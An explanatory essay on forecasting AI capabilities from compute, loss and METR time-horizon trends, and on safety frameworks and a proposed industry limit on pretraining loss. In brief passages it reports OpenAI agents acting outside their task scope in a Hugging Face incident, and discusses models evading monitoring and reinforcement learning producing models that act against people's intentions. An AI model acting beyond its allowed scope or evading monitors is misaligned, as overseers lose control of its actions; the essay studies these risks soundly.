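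Text is likely to run short gradually, because developers can repeat it, filter it and replace it piece by piece. Ideas also tend to get harder to find gradually. Power supply usually tightens slowly, as queues for grid connections and turbines lengthen, but political decisions can block a site suddenly. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

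The supply of chips and money could fail much faster. A war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could stop most of the supply of advanced chips within days. Epoch AI finds China more exposed to chip supply disruptions than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Investment depends on what people expect AI to earn, and expectations can change in a week. The AI100 panel attributes more than 15 percent of the American stock market's gains in 2025 to Nvidia alone, so a fall in AI shares could make it harder for the whole industry to raise money.

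Even a sudden failure would not make AI worse, since existing chips would keep working. If chip sales stopped for a year, the world would have about 40 percent of the computing power expected from the trend. If the share used for training stayed the same, reducible loss would be about 18 percent above its trend. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms on the chips they had.

AI's growing role in research weakens that last protection. Human researchers can keep thinking when the supply of chips stops, but AI systems doing research run on the same chips as training and experiments. The more of the research AI does, the more a chip shortage would slow compute growth and algorithmic progress at the same time.

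## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from trends

Governments and AI companies follow trends in computing power and loss mainly to predict when a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power grid or automate AI research without oversight. A forecaster has to make four links to get from inputs to harm, each with its own assumption.

| Link | What the forecaster assumes |
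|---|---|
| Inputs to loss | Companies keep adding compute and data at the expected rate, and the scaling law holds for larger models |
| Loss to general ability | Later training adds about as much as it did before |
| General ability to a dangerous ability | The dangerous ability improves in step with the average |
| Dangerous ability to harm | Someone with access uses it, or a model acts on its own, and defences do not keep up |

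If each of the four assumptions has an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, there is a 41 percent chance that all four are right and the forecast comes true for the reasons given. The chance of harm is a different number, because an assumption can also fail by predicting too little capability, as the second one did when reinforcement learning raised ability with almost no change in loss.

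Some forecasters shorten the chain by leaving out loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares two ways to do this. A one-step forecast predicts a model's benchmark score directly from its release date or training compute. A two-step forecast first predicts a general measure, such as an Elo rating (the kind used to rank chess players), then converts it to a benchmark score with an S-curve. Both methods assume that whatever drove past progress will continue, and the two-step method also depends on the third link in the table.

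The last link is the hardest to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one way to measure it for biological weapons. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. This measures how much a current model helps, but to find a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same simulation with several generations of models.

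### A date for month-long tasks

METR's time horizons allow a simple forecast of when AI models will reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, so reaching a month takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. That would take 52 months at seven months per doubling, which gives mid-2029, or 27 months at 3.6 months per doubling, which gives mid-2027.

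The forecast date depends on the starting point as well as the slope. The newsletter Understanding AI also assumed a doubling every six or seven months, but it started from GPT-5's horizon of about three hours and projected that AI would reach tasks of four 40-hour weeks in 2028. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. From there, reaching 160 hours takes only 2.6 more doublings, which would happen by September 2027 at the recent pace or June 2028 at the old one.

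All these dates are for a 50 percent success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that horizons at 80 percent success were about five times shorter. If that ratio holds, reaching the milestone at 80 percent success takes another 2.3 doublings, which adds 16 months at the old pace or 8 at the new one.

Farmer and Lafond's work on costs offers a rough error band for the forecast of mid-2029:

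1. In their data, a technology's typical yearly shock was about 0.76 times its average yearly progress, if we ignore a small constant.
2. METR had about six years of data in March 2025, and the forecast looks 4.3 years ahead.
3. Their error formula gives 0.76 × √(4.3 + 4.3²/6), or about 2.1 years of progress.
4. Their correction for shocks that carry over into the next year raises this to about 2.6 years.

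The range within one standard deviation of mid-2029 therefore runs from late 2026 to early 2032. By the same method, even without the correction, the 27 hours reported in November 2026 were only about one standard deviation above the 7 hours that the old trend predicted. With a band this wide, the miss would have looked like chance, but Epoch AI's tests suggest that the slope had changed.

This calculation is only an illustration. Horizons grow faster than any cost in Farmer and Lafond's data fell, so step 1 extends their relationship well beyond the technologies it was based on. METR also changed its tasks between the two dates, whereas costs have a fixed unit. Most importantly, the band covers only the uncertainty about when models will reach a score on METR's tasks. It leaves out the uncertainty in the last two links, from general ability to a dangerous ability and from there to harm.

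### Forecasts that events have tested

AISI's hacking tests come closest to measuring a trend in a dangerous ability directly. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, the implied yearly growth rose from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Anyone who had planned around the first estimate would have had to redo their plans after three months.

Forecasts about software have been both too high and too low. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best published score at that point was about 81 percent. That is a good result for a forecast made about a year ahead, though a score capped at 100 percent leaves less room for error than a time horizon does.

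The researcher Ryan Greenblatt was surprised twice, in opposite directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, so Greenblatt judged progress to be only somewhat faster than before. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

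Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, called its report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought a naive reading of it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already expected something similar.

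METR's new tests that November included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor as welcoming the tests and finding the results unsurprising. Within one month, METR had published evidence that fitted both a fast forecast and a sceptical one, so people with either view had little reason to change it.

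### Whether to extend the line

The main argument for extrapolation is its record in the cost hindcasts, including its success against expert forecasts of energy costs. Pachocki (2026) gave another argument in *An Alien Mind*, writing that OpenAI's internal results led him to expect that progress could continue at its present speed until AI drives its own development. Outsiders can't check those results, and the same essay describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them.

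Extrapolating a change in speed is much riskier than extrapolating the speed itself. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That result depends heavily on the compounding, because horizons grow much faster if their doubling time halves every year than if it stays at 3.6 months.

| Horizon | Steady doubling time | Doubling time that halves each year |
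|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | February 2028 |

The choice of curve moves the first date by two months and the second by eight. Extrapolation is therefore a reasonable guide to the next year or so, when the plausible curves are still close together, but a poor guide to anything that depends on several years of further acceleration.

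Critics of extrapolation doubt what is being measured more than they doubt that the trend will continue. *General capability*, a forum post, describes two steps, from a test score to the skill the test is supposed to measure, and from that skill to what people care about. Both steps usually preserve rankings, so a model with a longer time horizon than another is probably the better programmer. But they preserve ratios and rates only if both are almost exact. A model with twice the horizon may be much more than twice as useful to an attacker, or hardly more useful at all, and a date calculated from a doubling time depends on this kind of ratio. Fithian found a similar problem within METR's tasks, where some tenfold increases in task length were much easier for AI than others.

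METR's judgement tasks support the critics' objection that trends measure the wrong thing, but much more strongly for automated research than for cyberattacks. An AI that automates research has to choose which questions are worth asking, and nobody can check that choice automatically. A program can check whether a cyberattack worked, however, and developers can use such checks for reinforcement learning. Pachocki also points out that an AI doesn't need to surpass people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things.

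Forecasters can also estimate the best performance that a given amount of compute can produce, which is closer to what safety planners need than the average. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for thousands of publicly released models. For most tasks, the best performance reliably achievable with a given compute budget followed an S-curve that stayed stable over time, but mathematical reasoning was the exception. Hacking may behave like mathematics, because a computer can check the answers in both. If it does, a limit estimated from past models would be least reliable for one of the abilities that worries people most.

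### Preparing when the date is uncertain

Some people argue that uncertainty about the date is a reason to prepare sooner, because a late warning costs more than an early one. The argument holds only under certain conditions, which a simple calculation makes clear. Let E be the cost of each month that safeguards are ready too early, and L the cost of each month that they are ready too late. The expected cost is lowest if the safeguards are ready on the date when the chance that the dangerous ability has already arrived is

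E / (E + L)

If having safeguards ready too late is as bad as having them ready too early, the planner should accept a 50 percent chance of being late and aim for the median date. If being late is nine times as bad, the acceptable chance falls to 10 percent. With a median forecast of mid-2029 and a standard deviation of 2.6 years, the safeguards should then be ready by about March 2026, more than three years before the median. If the standard deviation were only 1.3 years, late 2027 would be early enough. So when being late is worse than being early, greater uncertainty makes the deadline earlier, even though the capability is as likely to arrive after the median date as before it.

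The ratio of nine is the weak point, because nobody has measured it. Early safeguards can also have serious downsides. Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. If a pause delayed those defences, E would be higher. With a wide enough error band and a high enough L, the formula would also justify urgent action against almost any imagined danger, so using it requires separate evidence that the harm is plausible and severe.

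Such evidence exists for hacking. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think the exact date matters little. They consider alignment, security and society's preparations already inadequate, so they would slow AI development now. A reader who agrees doesn't need a trend forecast to support a slowdown, although a forecast would still help in deciding how long the slowdown should last.

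### When harm waits for adoption

Even a correct forecast of an ability may give the wrong date for its effects. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they disagree with faster forecasts mostly about how soon those abilities will have effects.

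In a 2025 post also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR wrote that models were improving very fast in some sense but could not reliably do fairly simple office work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. METR was unsure what the trend meant for the real world.

A lag is likely wherever people have to buy a system, learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it. It is less likely for an attacker, who needs no regulator's approval and can tolerate many failed attempts. Some harms also don't require anyone to adopt anything. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's agents acted outside the scope of their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they did not try to manipulate people. Slow adoption should therefore delay economic effects more than cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call for more work on society's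 resilience, which takes time to build.

### Forecasts inside company rules

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The frameworks also say when the developer will test for these abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The interval between tests and the safety margin both depend on a forecast of these abilities, even if the framework does not contain one.

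Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of improvements from later training. Horizons grew 1.8-fold in six months when they doubled every seven months, but they grow 3.2-fold in that time if they double every 3.6 months. To keep growth between tests at 1.8-fold, a company would have to test about every three months.

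Safety margins shrink in the same way. Suppose a company starts to build safeguards when a model reaches a quarter of the task length it considers dangerous. Two doublings remain, which used to take 14 months and now take about 7. If the safeguards take ten months to build, the same rule used to leave enough time but no longer does.

Legal thresholds based on training compute can also go out of date. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less.

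A framework can also use a forecast as a trigger. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution must also be a plausible cause. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

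A trigger that includes expected progress gives a company more time to act. However, outsiders cannot check an expectation, and a company under commercial pressure could lower its expectations. Anthropic's wording reduces this risk because either observed or expected progress can activate the trigger. But when the company redacts most of the evidence about its own pace of progress, as it did in METR's report, outsiders can't fully check the observed progress either.

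### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a range that could be only months away.

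The companies would first have to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,190. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss is 0.92 per token. If the other uses 1,700 tokens, its loss is 0.70, and it appears to have reached the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would easily fix this, and several OpenAI employees quickly said that adjusting for it would not be hard.

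*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes three objections from Kaplan that are harder to answer. The first is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Ivanov compared reasoning models with public weights whose underlying pretrained models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the index would otherwise rise 14 points a year, it would rise about 7 under the limit. Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to the leading companies, and says the limit could at most halve the pace of progress.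 Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. They could change their training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable, with almost no downside. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite at the first Z in the test, yet the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual tokenizer or a new training objective was an attempt to cheat or a genuine improvement.

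The third objection concerns safety. If companies can't improve pretraining, they may rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements and had listed the proposal's failure to cover later training as a weakness.

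Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the unused methods, progress could jump back towards the old trend. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply, because the limit would gain time and give the industry a standard to improve.

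Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures. Lorica plans to watch how much of model development AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures track danger more directly than loss does, but they have much shorter records, so a forecast of when a model will cross a limit on any of them would be less certain. They also become available later than loss, since a developer can't test a finished model for evasion until it has been trained.
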